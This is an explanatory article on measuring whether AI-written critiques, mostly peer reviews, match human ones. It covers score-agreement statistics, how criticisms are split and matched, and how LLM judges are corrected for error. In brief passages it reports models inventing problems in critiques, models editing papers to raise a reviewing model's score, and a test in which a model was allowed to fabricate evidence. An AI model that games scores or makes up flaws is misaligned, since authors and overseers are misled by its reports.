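# Measuring whether machine critique matches human critique, and what agreement on scores does not show

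## Critiques, scores and reference reviews

A critique is a written assessment of a piece of work, such as a referee's report on a scientific paper or a programmer's comments on a colleague's code. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write critiques too, and researchers compare them with what human experts write about the same work. Most critiques come with a verdict, a summary judgement such as a score, a decision to accept or reject, or a preference for one of two answers. Verdicts are easy to compare, since it takes only a second to calculate how closely two columns of scores correspond. Authors learn what to fix from the written part, but comparing that takes far more effort, because two reviewers can make the same objection in different words or use nearly the same words for different objections.

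### What a critique contains

Conference review forms collect written critiques and scores separately. ICML, a major machine learning conference, asked its 2026 reviewers to describe each paper's strengths and weaknesses in writing, covering soundness, presentation, significance and originality. Reviewers then rated each of those four from 1 to 4 and gave an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The text should support the scores, and reviewers who rated soundness "fair" or "poor" had to justify the rating in the written part. But the form had no rule for converting one into the other. For instance, an overall recommendation of 3 meant that a paper had clear merits but its weaknesses outweighed them, which was left to the reviewer to judge.

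Some of what a reviewer writes has no bearing on the verdict. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, tells reviewers to support their recommendation with one or two key reasons and to put further advice separately, as help for the authors. Its 2026 guide reprints a sample review that recommends rejecting a paper on reinforcement learning. The reviewer opens with four grounds for rejection and, much further down, lists fourteen improvements "that did not impact the score". These range from adding a missing hyphen in "Q-learning" to testing against another family of methods. Few readers could tell from the score alone which comments had affected it, so they would have to guess if the reviewer left out the heading.

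To compare two critiques, researchers first split each into separate criticisms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, call each one a "review item" and define it as a single atomic criticism of one specific aspect of a paper; other researchers call them points or concerns. In one of their examples, a human reviewer of a physical-sciences paper asked for a comparison with an established simulation method in one figure, and also asked whether the authors would recommend a particular class of methods for describing how electrons interact. Those are two criticisms, and the authors could answer one and ignore the other. The human reviews in that study, of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, averaged about nine criticisms each and ranged from one to 72.

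### Where models write critiques

Peer review is the most visible use of machine critique. For the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26), the organisers gave an AI review to all 22,977 main-track papers that went to full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the system wrote the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper, and that slightly more than half of the people who answered a survey question about the AI reviews found them useful. Each AI review was clearly labelled and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. It listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation, so there was no machine score to compare with the human ones. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, again without ratings, and assigned reviewers will see the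 AI review only after they have submitted their own.

Machine critique also gets into peer review unofficially, which complicates comparisons between machine and human reviews because some recent "human" reviews are probably machine-written in part. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, surveyed the rules at 111 venues in May 2026 and found that 28 of 48 medical journals, but only 13 of 63 conferences on AI and language processing, forbade reviewers to use AI. Some reviewers use it even when it is forbidden. ICML ran an experiment in 2026 that barred some reviewers from all LLM use, and Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that 22.5% of the barred reviewers who answered an anonymous survey admitted using one anyway.

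Developers also use machine critiques in training, where one model judges another's answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a judge for mathematical proofs that lists the faults it finds and then scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1.

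Model critiques might also help people oversee AI work they cannot fully check, by pointing to the place where something looks wrong. Checking one suspicious step is usually easier than checking everything. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which a 2022 definition quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The evidence so far is encouraging but mixed. In earlier experiments cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), model critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in model-written code, but the critiques sometimes included made-up problems. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* had identified no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

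Written reasons matter most when a supervisor cannot judge the work alone. A score of 4 without reasons helps little, because it gives the supervisor no claims to check.

### Comparing with a human reference

In *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sort methods for evaluating a machine's critique, known as meta-evaluation, into four groups. Researchers can ask human experts to rate the critique, compare it with one that a human wrote, have another language model rate it, or examine particular aspects of it, such as clarity or the use of evidence. Only comparison with a human critique directly tests whether the machine and the human object to the same things.

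Researchers compare the machine's critique with a human one, called the reference critique, which may be one person's review or a pool of several reviews of the same work. They split both critiques into separate criticisms and look for matches, meaning pairs that make the same objection to the same part of the work. Often they use a language model, called an LLM judge, to find the matches. They then calculate coverage, also known as recall (the share of the human criticisms that the machine also raised), and precision (the share of the machine's criticisms that match a human one). Where a paper has two or more human reviews, they can compare one person's review with another's in the same way. This gives a human baseline, without which a coverage figure is hard to interpret.

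*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to score critiques systematically, defines the reference as an ideal critique that comments accurately and thoroughly on the work. People rarely write such critiques because they take too much effort, so Sun and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write their references. (The paper also uses "precision" in another sense, for the share of a critique's statements that are factual.) Peer review offers human references in large numbers, since several conferences and journals publish their reviews. But these are not ideal critiques, because reviewers write down only what they noticed and thought worth mentioning in the time they had.

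The studies that *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) draws on found that two human reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different problems, so one review is a poor list of a paper's faults. When a machine raises a problem that is absent from the reference review, the machine may be wrong or the human may have missed it, and comparing the two reviews does not show which. Pooling several reviews produces a longer list, but still an incomplete one. Wu and colleagues count this dependence on the reference among the method's main weaknesses, along with the risk that a crude measure of overlap will penalise a valid point for its wording.

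Authors revise their papers in response to reviews, and the version that stays online is often the revised one. A model given the revised version cannot find faults that have already been fixed, so its coverage will look worse than it should. Fichtl and colleagues avoided this by collecting ICLR 2026 submissions before the revised versions appeared. Kim and colleagues used preprints that authors had posted before review.

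### Three questions

It helps to keep three questions apart. Do the verdicts agree? Do the reasons agree? Are the reasons good?

Researchers first measured score agreement, meaning how closely machine and human verdicts on the same works match, partly because they had nothing else to compare. According to Wu and colleagues, until about 2023 automated systems mostly handled smaller tasks, such as predicting a paper's acceptance or score, and could not produce a complete, high-quality review. Kim and colleagues complain that most evaluations still measure only score agreement, although two reviews can make the same recommendation while identifying entirely different problems.

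Reason agreement is the extent to which reviewers base their verdicts on the same criticisms. Reviewers can share a criticism but disagree about how severe it is or how prominently to raise it. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) notes that earlier studies found that model and human comments overlap and that authors find the models' comments useful, but that neither result shows that models stress the same problems as human reviewers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), a comparison on 300 ICLR submissions, also treats ratings and priorities separately, and warns against treating the models' version of either as interchangeable with the human one.

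Someone who can check a criticism against the work can judge whether its reasons are good without a human critique for comparison. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews. For each criticism, a scientist first decided whether it was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. If it was correct, the scientist rated its significance. If it was also at least marginally significant, the scientist judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

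Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Two reviewers who misread the same table can agree in their reasons and both be wrong. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This finding is about quality, and it could hold even if the AI and human reviews had no criticisms in common.

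### An invented example

Suppose a machine learning paper reports that a new method beats older ones on a standard test. A human expert reviews it and gives it 4 out of 10, for these reasons:

- H1: test data leaked into the training data (fatal)
- H2: the experiments use a single random seed (major)
- H3: there is no comparison with the strongest baseline (major)
- H4: the colours in Figure 2 are unreadable (minor)

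A language model reviews the same paper. It also gives 4 out of 10, with this list:

- M1: there is no comparison with the strongest baseline
- M2: the experiments use only one dataset
- M3: Figure 2 lacks axis labels
- M4: the paper does not state its computing cost
- M5: the authors have not released their code (false, since the code is in the appendix)
- M6: the discussion of related work is thin

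Researchers test a method on examples that were not in its training data, because otherwise a good result may only show that it memorised the answers. If the test examples leaked into the training data, as H1 alleges, the paper's main result has no support. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance choices made during training; with only one seed, the reported result may be a lucky run. A baseline is an existing method that the new one has to beat, and beating a weak one proves little.

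Both reviewers gave the paper a 4, which is close to the mean human score of 4.3 that Fichtl and colleagues found in a sample of 50 submissions to ICLR 2026. Accepted papers in that sample averaged about 5.2 and rejected ones about 3.7. Reviewers with very different complaints could both give a paper a 4.

The lists look quite different. H3 and M1 are the same objection. H4 and M3 both concern Figure 2, but labelling the axes would not fix the unreadable colours. M2, M4 and M6 have no counterpart on the human's list, but they could still be correct, since the human may not have noticed those problems or may not have cared about them. M5 is wrong, as anyone who opened the appendix would see. The machine's list also omits H1, the paper's only fatal flaw.

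If the authors received only the machine's review and followed all of it, they would add a second dataset, label the axes, report how much computing they used, read more widely and point to the appendix. They would also run the comparison with the strongest baseline, but on the same leaked test data.

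## What agreement on scores measures

Researchers measure score agreement in several ways, and a machine reviewer can do well on one measure and badly on another. None of these measures uses the text of the reviews.

### Correlation, error and kappa

Suppose the human reviewer in the invented example scores four more papers, so the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The 4 is for the paper with the leaked test data. Three other models then score the same five papers.

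| Reviewer | Scores | Pearson | Spearman | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | | | |
| Generous model | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Squeezed model | 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Constant model | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | undefined | undefined | 1.6 |

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. The generous model adds two points to every human score, so the pairs fall exactly on a line and its correlation is 1. The squeezed model's correlation is almost as high, although its scores hardly differ from one another. Yet an editor who accepted every paper with a score of 6 or more would accept two papers using the human's scores, four using the generous model's and none using the squeezed model's.

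Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. It measures how closely two reviewers agree on the order of the papers, and a single extreme score affects it less than it affects Pearson correlation. Neither correlation changes when a reviewer scores every paper too high by the same amount.

Mean absolute error is the average gap between paired scores, regardless of direction. It reflects the generous model's bias. But the generous model ranked all five papers correctly and still had a higher error than the constant model, which gave every paper a 5 without reading any of them. Guessing the middle score works better the more the human scores cluster there, so an error figure means little unless it is compared with the error of a constant guess.

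Accept-or-reject decisions have their own measures. Percent agreement is the share of papers on which two reviewers decide the same way, and it can be high just because one decision is common. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90% of papers, and neither one's decisions have anything to do with the other's. They both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the papers and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

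κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that independent decisions at the same rates would produce. Both are 0.82, so kappa is 0. If the two reviewers agreed on 91% of papers, kappa would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Kappa depends heavily on the rates, so 82% agreement between two reviewers who each accept half of all papers gives a kappa of 0.64. In its basic form, kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so on a ten-point scale a 1 against a 10 counts the same as a 5 against a 6.

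In the original example, the human and the model both gave the paper with the leaked data a 4. The error between their scores is zero, but their critiques share only one criticism.

### GPT-5 Pro and paid experts

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes their ratings and written critiques. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro the same papers and rating guidelines in a single prompt. Both the experts and the model rated each paper on seven criteria, using a percentile from 0 to 100 relative to serious recent research in the same area. The model had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving any ratings.

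On the 45 papers rated by both humans and GPT-5 Pro, the model's overall ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.517 with the human average, while two humans rating the same paper correlated at 0.432. The first figure compares the model with an average and the second compares two individuals, so they don't show that the model agrees with experts better than experts agree with each other. A person's rating depends partly on the paper and partly on the person, who may be strict or may know the topic unusually well. Averaging several people's ratings cancels some of the personal part, so almost any sensible rating will correlate better with an average than with one individual's rating. The human averages here came from a mean of 1.9 raters per paper.

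The Spearman–Brown adjustment estimates how well the model would have correlated with a single human. If two raters correlate at r, the average of k raters has a variance (1 + (k − 1)r) / k times that of one rater. The model's covariance with the average is the same as its typical covariance with one rater, so only the variance needs correcting:

correlation with one rater = correlation with the average × √[(1 + (k − 1)r) / k]

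With r = 0.432 and k = 1.9, the fraction is 1.389 / 1.9 = 0.731, and its square root is 0.855. Multiplying 0.517 by 0.855 gives 0.442. Klotzbücher and colleagues report 0.444, and the difference probably comes from rounding k to 1.9.

So the model's ordering of the papers agrees with one expert's about as well as a second expert's would. The sample is too small to support a stronger claim, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.70 for the model's unadjusted figure and from 0.13 to 0.66 for the human one. A rater can also exceed the human figure, though people often treat it as an upper limit. By the same reasoning, a rater who captured exactly what the experts have in common, and nothing else, would correlate with each of them at √0.432, or about 0.66.

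GPT-5 Pro does much worse on Pearson correlation. Its correlation with the human average was 0.342, compared with 0.565 between two humans, and the same adjustment would lower the model's figure to about 0.30. The most likely explanation is the extreme ratings, which affect Pearson correlation more than Spearman. GPT-5 Pro's ratings were fairly close to the humans' for papers in the 40 to 80 range, but when the humans rated a paper very high or very low, the model's rating was usually closer to the middle. Klotzbücher and colleagues suspect that this comes from training that discourages extreme answers.

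The model also gave higher ratings than the humans, averaging 80.6 against their 74.2, a bias of 6.4 points. Its mean absolute error was still slightly lower than that between two humans (10.3 points against 11.0), but this comparison too measures the model against an average of human ratings, while the humans are measured against each other.

The criteria differ widely in how far the experts themselves agreed:

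| Criterion | Spearman, two humans | Spearman, GPT-5 Pro and human average | GPT-5 Pro's bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.432 | 0.517 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.400 | 0.388 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.362 | 0.536 | +4.5 |
| Logic and communication | 0.225 | 0.276 | +9.6 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.179 | 0.459 | +7.9 |
| Global relevance | 0.130 | 0.429 | +6.1 |
| Open science | −0.033 | 0.125 | −17.0 |

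On open science, which includes sharing data and code, one expert's rating did not predict the other's. GPT-5 Pro's ratings were 17 points lower than the humans', perhaps because it saw only the PDF and could not look for material posted elsewhere. We can learn little about the model from a low correlation on this criterion, because the experts hardly agreed with each other.

The experts agreed more on the overall rating than on any of the six specific criteria. Some of that gap may come from noise averaging out when a person forms an overall view. But it also suggests, even before anyone compares written criticisms, that two experts can give a paper about the same overall rating while disagreeing about what is good and bad in it.

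### Low error with poorer reviews

*Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured both the scores and the criticisms of 15 AI reviewers on 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. On a ten-point scale, the scores from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a mean absolute error of 1.03, compared with 1.14 for GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. Someone choosing between the two by score error would pick Qwen3-8B, but it raised only 25% of the weaknesses listed by the human reviewer it matched best, while GPT-5.2 raised 42%.

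GPT-5.2 wrote longer lists of weaknesses, which helps coverage, but only 19% of the weaknesses it listed matched a human one, compared with 28% for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues still judged GPT-5.2's reviews richer and deeper. They point out that human scores cluster at particular values, so a model can fit the scores without reviewing well.

Their published distribution shows how easy that is. About 70% of the human scores in the test set were a 5 or a 6, partly because the researchers had dropped papers on which the reviewers' ratings differed widely. Always answering 6 would miss the individual human scores by about 0.97 on average, a smaller error than either model's. Only two of the 15 systems did better than 0.97, and both had been specially trained on peer reviews. One of them, OpenReviewer-8B, had an error of 0.86 but covered just 19% of the weaknesses identified by the best-matching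 reviewer. The comparison is rough because it depends on whether errors are measured against each review or against a paper's average score, but averaging would, if anything, make the constant guess more accurate.

Li and colleagues also report contrary evidence. Among the nine general-purpose models they tested, those that identified more of the weaknesses human reviewers found tended to have lower rating error (correlation −0.781). They conclude that a model must find the same strengths and weaknesses as human experts for its scores to match theirs. If so, score agreement would be a decent sign of shared reasons.

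However, the correlation depends heavily on two Llama models, which had the lowest coverage (16%) and by far the largest rating errors (above 2.3). The published figures for the other seven models give a correlation of only about −0.27. Very weak reviewers may well be bad at both tasks, but among the better ones rating error seems to reveal little about coverage. Even the full correlation only compares models with each other, so it doesn't show whether a model that gives a particular paper the human score has also found the human's reasons.

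### Prompts, reruns and edited papers

Score agreement also depends on how researchers ask for the score. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had six models review 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for major conferences on language processing. They tried five prompts, from a bare request for a review to one that included the venue's guidelines and told the model to act as a senior expert. ACL Rolling Review's human reviewers give an overall score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

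Always answering 2.5 would have given a mean absolute error of 0.68. Averaged over the five prompts, every model did worse, though GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reached 0.65 with its best prompt. Qwen3.6-35B's correlation averaged 0.281, compared with 0.264 between two human reviewers, but Hatzel and colleagues compared each model score with the closest human score and gave the human reviewers no such advantage. The human figure is also low. Earlier studies that they cite found correlations between human reviewers from about 0.14 to 0.55, the higher figure after a correction for how each reviewer uses the scale. How hard it is to match human agreement therefore depends on the venue and the statistics.

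Changing the prompt made a large difference. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini had an error of 0.58 with its best prompt and 0.88 on average. No prompt was best for all models, or even for the same model on both accepted and rejected papers. Repeating a run with the same prompt barely changed the overall error and correlation, but for 40.5% of papers, three identical runs did not all give the same score. These differences cancel out over hundreds of papers, but they can still affect an author who gets one review.

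Authors can also push the score up. Hatzel and colleagues set up a loop in which Qwen3.6-35B reviewed a paper, edited it in response and reviewed it again, ten times. In one version, the model was told to make only superficial edits, such as clearer wording or reorganised text. The score rose for 36% of papers and fell for 22%. Scores also vary between runs without any edits. When the model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% went up and 28% went down. The edits had a real but small effect (a Cohen's d of 0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation). Surprisingly, allowing the model to make up evidence worked less well, perhaps because the additions contradicted the rest of the paper or because the model mostly declined to invent results.

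The model's score rose after the edits, although the experiments stayed the same. Some of the edits may have improved the papers, and no human reviewed the edited versions, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from gaming the score.

Hatzel and colleagues checked content as well as scores, using a language model to look for each human-stated weakness in the machine reviews. GPT-5.4's reviews did best, containing about half of the weaknesses. They had not tested the judging model against human annotators, so the figure is provisional. They conclude that the scores "may be right for the wrong reasons".

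### Preferences between research proposals

Sometimes the verdict is a choice between two pieces of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by a model from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

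At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that researchers outside the original discussion would agree with the preferred answer on 77% of these pairs. This estimate is based on comparing one outside researcher's score for each proposal, and the two scores often came from different people. A stricter method, which uses only pairs where the same outside researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs.

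The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. All the other models were within the range that guessing could produce. Chance agreement is 50% here, so 60% gives a kappa of 0.2, and the human figure of 77% gives 0.54. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of how well AI carries out tasks on its own. With only 92 pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The human figure also comes from the cases where people were surest, after a discussion that the models did not have.

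TASTE collects reasons but does not score them. The researchers wrote comments on the proposals, and Baig and colleagues recorded and transcribed the discussions. In some experiments, models justified each choice in about 100 words. A model's result depends only on which proposal it prefers, so it would get full credit for picking the right one even if every researcher would reject its reasons.

In the unscored transcripts, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% one researcher had misread the proposal. These causes call for different remedies, but the agreement rate is the same whichever of them caused the disagreement.

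The models' justifications helped explain their failures. When both proposals answered the same question, models often chose the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but on only 18 pairs. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier preferences, the models often looked for techniques that particular researchers liked. This could raise a model's agreement with those ten people without making it better at judging research.

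### What a high figure supports

A high correlation justifies using a model's scores for some of the same purposes as human scores. If a model orders papers about as well as another expert would, a funder with hundreds of applications can use it to decide which ones to read first. The model can also serve as an additional rater. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, the average scores of two panels of 1.9 Unjournal experts each would correlate at about 0.59. Adding one equally good rater to each panel would raise the correlation to 0.69. This assumes that the added raters' errors are independent of the others', which would be false if people and models both scored polished writing too highly.

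Decisions that use a fixed cut-off need more than a high correlation. The editor would have to correct for bias first, and should be wary of a model that avoids extreme scores, because it is likely to overrate the worst papers. In each case, the evidence also has to come from the same model and prompt, used on similar papers whose authors were not writing for that model.

High agreement is also some evidence that the model responds to things that affect human judgements, which may be the faults the human reviewers found or things that tend to accompany faults. In the *Review Arcade* sample, rejected papers were on average much shorter than accepted ones, so a reviewer who looked only at length would probably have agreed with the humans to some extent. In the invented example, an editor who trusts the model's score of 4 can reasonably expect a human to give the paper about a 4 too, but cannot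 tell from the score that the test data leaked.

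## When two criticisms count as the same

To find out whether the model in the invented example noticed the leaked test data, researchers have to compare its criticisms with the human's. They split both critiques into separate criticisms, pair each of the human's with each of the model's, and decide which pairs match. Four human criticisms and six from the model give 24 pairs, and only one pair, H3 and M1, contains the same objection.

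The example makes this look easy because its lists are short and already split. Real reviews are messier.

### Splitting a critique

Many reviewers separate their points with bullets or with words such as "first" and "second", and Kim and colleagues split the human reviews by hand at these markers. Someone still has to decide how much to count as one criticism. The physical-sciences reviewer who wanted a comparison with an established simulation method added that the authors should at least mention the method in the main text. Kim and colleagues count these as one criticism, but another reader could reasonably count two.

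How someone divides a review into criticisms changes the results. Suppose the human reviewer in the invented example had put H2 and H3 into one sentence: "The experiments use a single random seed and leave out the strongest baseline." Anyone who counted that sentence as one criticism would have to decide whether M1, which raises only the second half, matches it. Someone else might split H1 into two criticisms, the leak and the lack of support for the main result.

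| How the human critique is split | Human criticisms | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| As listed | 4 | 25% |
| H2 and H3 together, half a match accepted | 3 | 33% |
| H2 and H3 together, half a match rejected | 3 | 0% |
| H1 divided in two | 5 | 20% |

Both reviews are the same in every row. Coverage figures from two studies that split reviews differently are therefore hard to compare.

Researchers can avoid some of this work by telling the model to write its criticisms separately, but then its list differs in form from the human reviewers' list. The AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study had to state a main point and back it with quotations, each followed by a comment of five to seven sentences. Human criticisms are often only a sentence or two long.

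The Unjournal instead has its evaluation managers condense the experts' reports into a short list of the main concerns. *Results*, an online chapter that accompanies the study by Klotzbücher and colleagues, warns that this can make a model look worse than it is. If an expert raised the same point as the model but the managers left it off their list, the model's criticism has nothing to match.

### Six reviews of each paper

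Kim and colleagues chose 82 papers, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The set included 38 papers in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences. For each paper, the researchers kept up to three of the first-round human reviews that the journal had published, and added three AI reviews, by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

Each model worked as an agent, able to take a series of actions on its own. It could open the manuscript, figures, supplementary files and code, run programs, and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so it could not find the published paper or the human reviews. They asked each model for at most five criticisms, most significant first, and told it to leave out minor ones.

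The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms each, about half as many as the human reviews. When an AI review lacks a criticism that a human made, the model may have failed to detect the problem, or it may have detected it but left it out of its top five.

The 45 scientists who rated the criticisms spent about three hours on each paper and took only papers they felt qualified to judge. A second scientist independently repeated the ratings for 27 papers. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper and recorded which AI reviews were at least as good. The survey form showed which reviews were by AI, so these comparisons were not blind. The scientists could also note anything that one AI reviewer raised and every other reviewer missed, and these notes later helped to test the matching.

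### Target, objection and evidence

Kim and colleagues divide each criticism into three parts. The target is the part of the paper that the reviewer is criticising, such as a figure, an equation or a claim. The objection is what the reviewer thinks is wrong with it. (Kim and colleagues call this part the "criticism".) The evidence is whatever the reviewer offers in support, such as a quotation from the paper or a reference to other work. Comparing two criticisms part by part gives four grades of similarity:

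| Grade | Match? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Different target | No | H1 (leaked test data) and M3 (no axis labels in Figure 2) |
| Same target, different objection | No | H4 (unreadable colours in Figure 2) and M3 |
| Same target and objection, different evidence | Yes | H3 and M1, if the human cites a paper and the model cites a public ranking |
| Same target, objection and evidence | Yes | H3 and M1, if both cite the same paper |

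M3 and H4 do not match under this rule, although both concern Figure 2. Kim and colleagues based the grades on how the scientists had described overlap in their comments, which gives some reassurance that experts would set the threshold for a match in about the same place.

The first two grades can be hard to tell apart. H2 is about the use of a single random seed, and M2 is about the use of a single dataset. They share a target if it is defined as "the experiments", but not if the targets are defined as the number of runs and the choice of data. The pair is not a match under either definition, so the uncertainty matters only if researchers also count shared targets. Shared targets are much more common than shared objections. In this study, one AI reviewer covered about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms when a match required the same objection, and 64% when it required only the same target.

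Vague criticisms are a bigger problem. Suppose the model had written only that Figure 2 is hard to read. A lenient judge would accept this as a match for H4, although the comment may refer to the missing axis labels. "The evaluation is unconvincing" could count as a match for H1, H2 and H3 unless the researchers allow each criticism only one match. A model could therefore raise its coverage by being less specific, which would make its review less useful to the authors.

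The definition also leaves out severity. One reviewer's fatal flaw can match another's passing remark.

### Word overlap and embeddings

The simplest way to compare two criticisms is to count the words they share, but this can mislead. H4 and M3 share the words "Figure 2" but make different objections. If the model had phrased M1 as "the authors never test against the current best method", M1 would have shared only the word "the" with H3, although the objection is the same.

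Embeddings handle rewording better. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction, and count a pair as a match if the similarity is above some threshold. But two different complaints about the same figure are also close in meaning, so a threshold low enough to catch reworded matches may also count H4 and M3 as a match.

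Kim and colleagues tested embeddings and LLM judges on 164 pairs of criticisms that people had labelled. Two embedding models, from OpenAI and Google, agreed with the human labels on 77.4% and 80.5% of the pairs, while six LLM judges agreed on 89.0% to 92.7%. Calling every pair a non-match would have agreed with the human labels on 57%. The embedding figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same 164 pairs.

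### Checking an LLM judge

The full study had roughly 65,000 pairs, too many to label by hand, so Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge. For each pair, it received both criticisms along with the paper's text, relevant images and supplementary material, and assigned one of the four grades.

The 164 labelled pairs came partly from the scientists' notes. If a scientist had written that only one AI reviewer raised a certain point, that point should not match anything in the other reviews. This gave the researchers 94 non-matching pairs. They found another 70 pairs that did match by going through the remaining AI criticisms by hand. GPT-5.4's answers compare with the labels as follows:

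| | Judge finds a match | Judge finds no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a match | 61 | 9 | 70 |
| Labelled a non-match | 3 | 91 | 94 |

Sensitivity is the share of real matches that the judge finds, here 61 of 70 (87.1%). Specificity is the share of non-matches that it correctly rejects, here 91 of 94 (96.8%). On the harder task of choosing among four grades, GPT-5.4 chose the labeled grade 83.5% of the time.

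Human labels vary too. In *Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026), four people used a five-point scale to rate how well AI reviews corresponded to human ones. Those with more reviewing experience gave an average of 3.75, and those with less gave 2.83. The more experienced group saw closer correspondence on rejected papers than on accepted ones (3.90 against 3.60), while the other group saw the reverse (2.60 against 3.05). With only four people rating whole reviews, this is little evidence of how often people disagree on a single pair of criticisms. Still, a judge that agrees with one person's labels might agree less with another's.

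### Correcting the match rate

Nearly all pairs of criticisms are non-matches. Even two identical lists of five different criticisms make 25 pairs, of which only five match. A specificity of 96.8% can therefore still produce as many false matches as there are real ones.

The size of the problem can be worked out from the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Let π be the true share of pairs that match and p the share that the judge reports, called the apparent rate. The judge's reported matches include the real ones it finds and the non-matches it wrongly accepts:

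p = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where a test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose the judge reports that 6% of pairs match. The corrected rate is

(0.06 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.028 / 0.839 ≈ 3.3%

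In 10,000 pairs, about 334 would really match. The judge would find 291 of these and wrongly accept about 309 of the other 9,666, for a total of 600 reported matches. So roughly half of the reported matches would be false, although the judge agreed with the human labels on 92.7% of the test pairs.

These numbers are close to real ones. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the correction lowered the match rate for pairs of criticisms from two different human reviewers from 6.0% to 3.4%. The rate between different AI reviewers hardly changed, going from 20.7% to 20.9%, because this judge's missed matches and false matches cancel out when about 20% of pairs match. The correction therefore raised the estimated ratio of AI agreement to human agreement from about three and a half to about six.

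The correction depends heavily on the three false matches in the test set. If the judge had made two such errors, the corrected rate in the invented case would be 4.6%, and with four it would be 2.1%. If the apparent rate is below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative number, which Kim and colleagues replace with zero. They include the uncertainty about the judge in their confidence intervals, and the interval for pairs of human reviewers runs from 0% to 7.7%.

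The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the full study as on the test pairs. The test set had 85 pairs from two AI reviews and 79 from an AI and a human review, but none from two human reviews. Kim and colleagues call the assumption plausible but untested.

Two differences between the test set and the full study give further reason to doubt the corrected rate, and both would make it too low. First, pairs with the same target, objection and evidence made up 22 of the 70 matches in the test set, but only about 5% of the matches that the judge reported between human and AI reviews. These near-paraphrases are presumably the easiest matches to spot, so the judge probably misses a larger share of matches in the full study than in the test. Second, the non-matches in the test set may have been unusually hard. About 29% of them shared a target, compared with about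 16% of the human–AI pairs that the judge rejected. If most of the judge's false matches are pairs that share a target, it will wrongly match a smaller share of non-matches in the full study.

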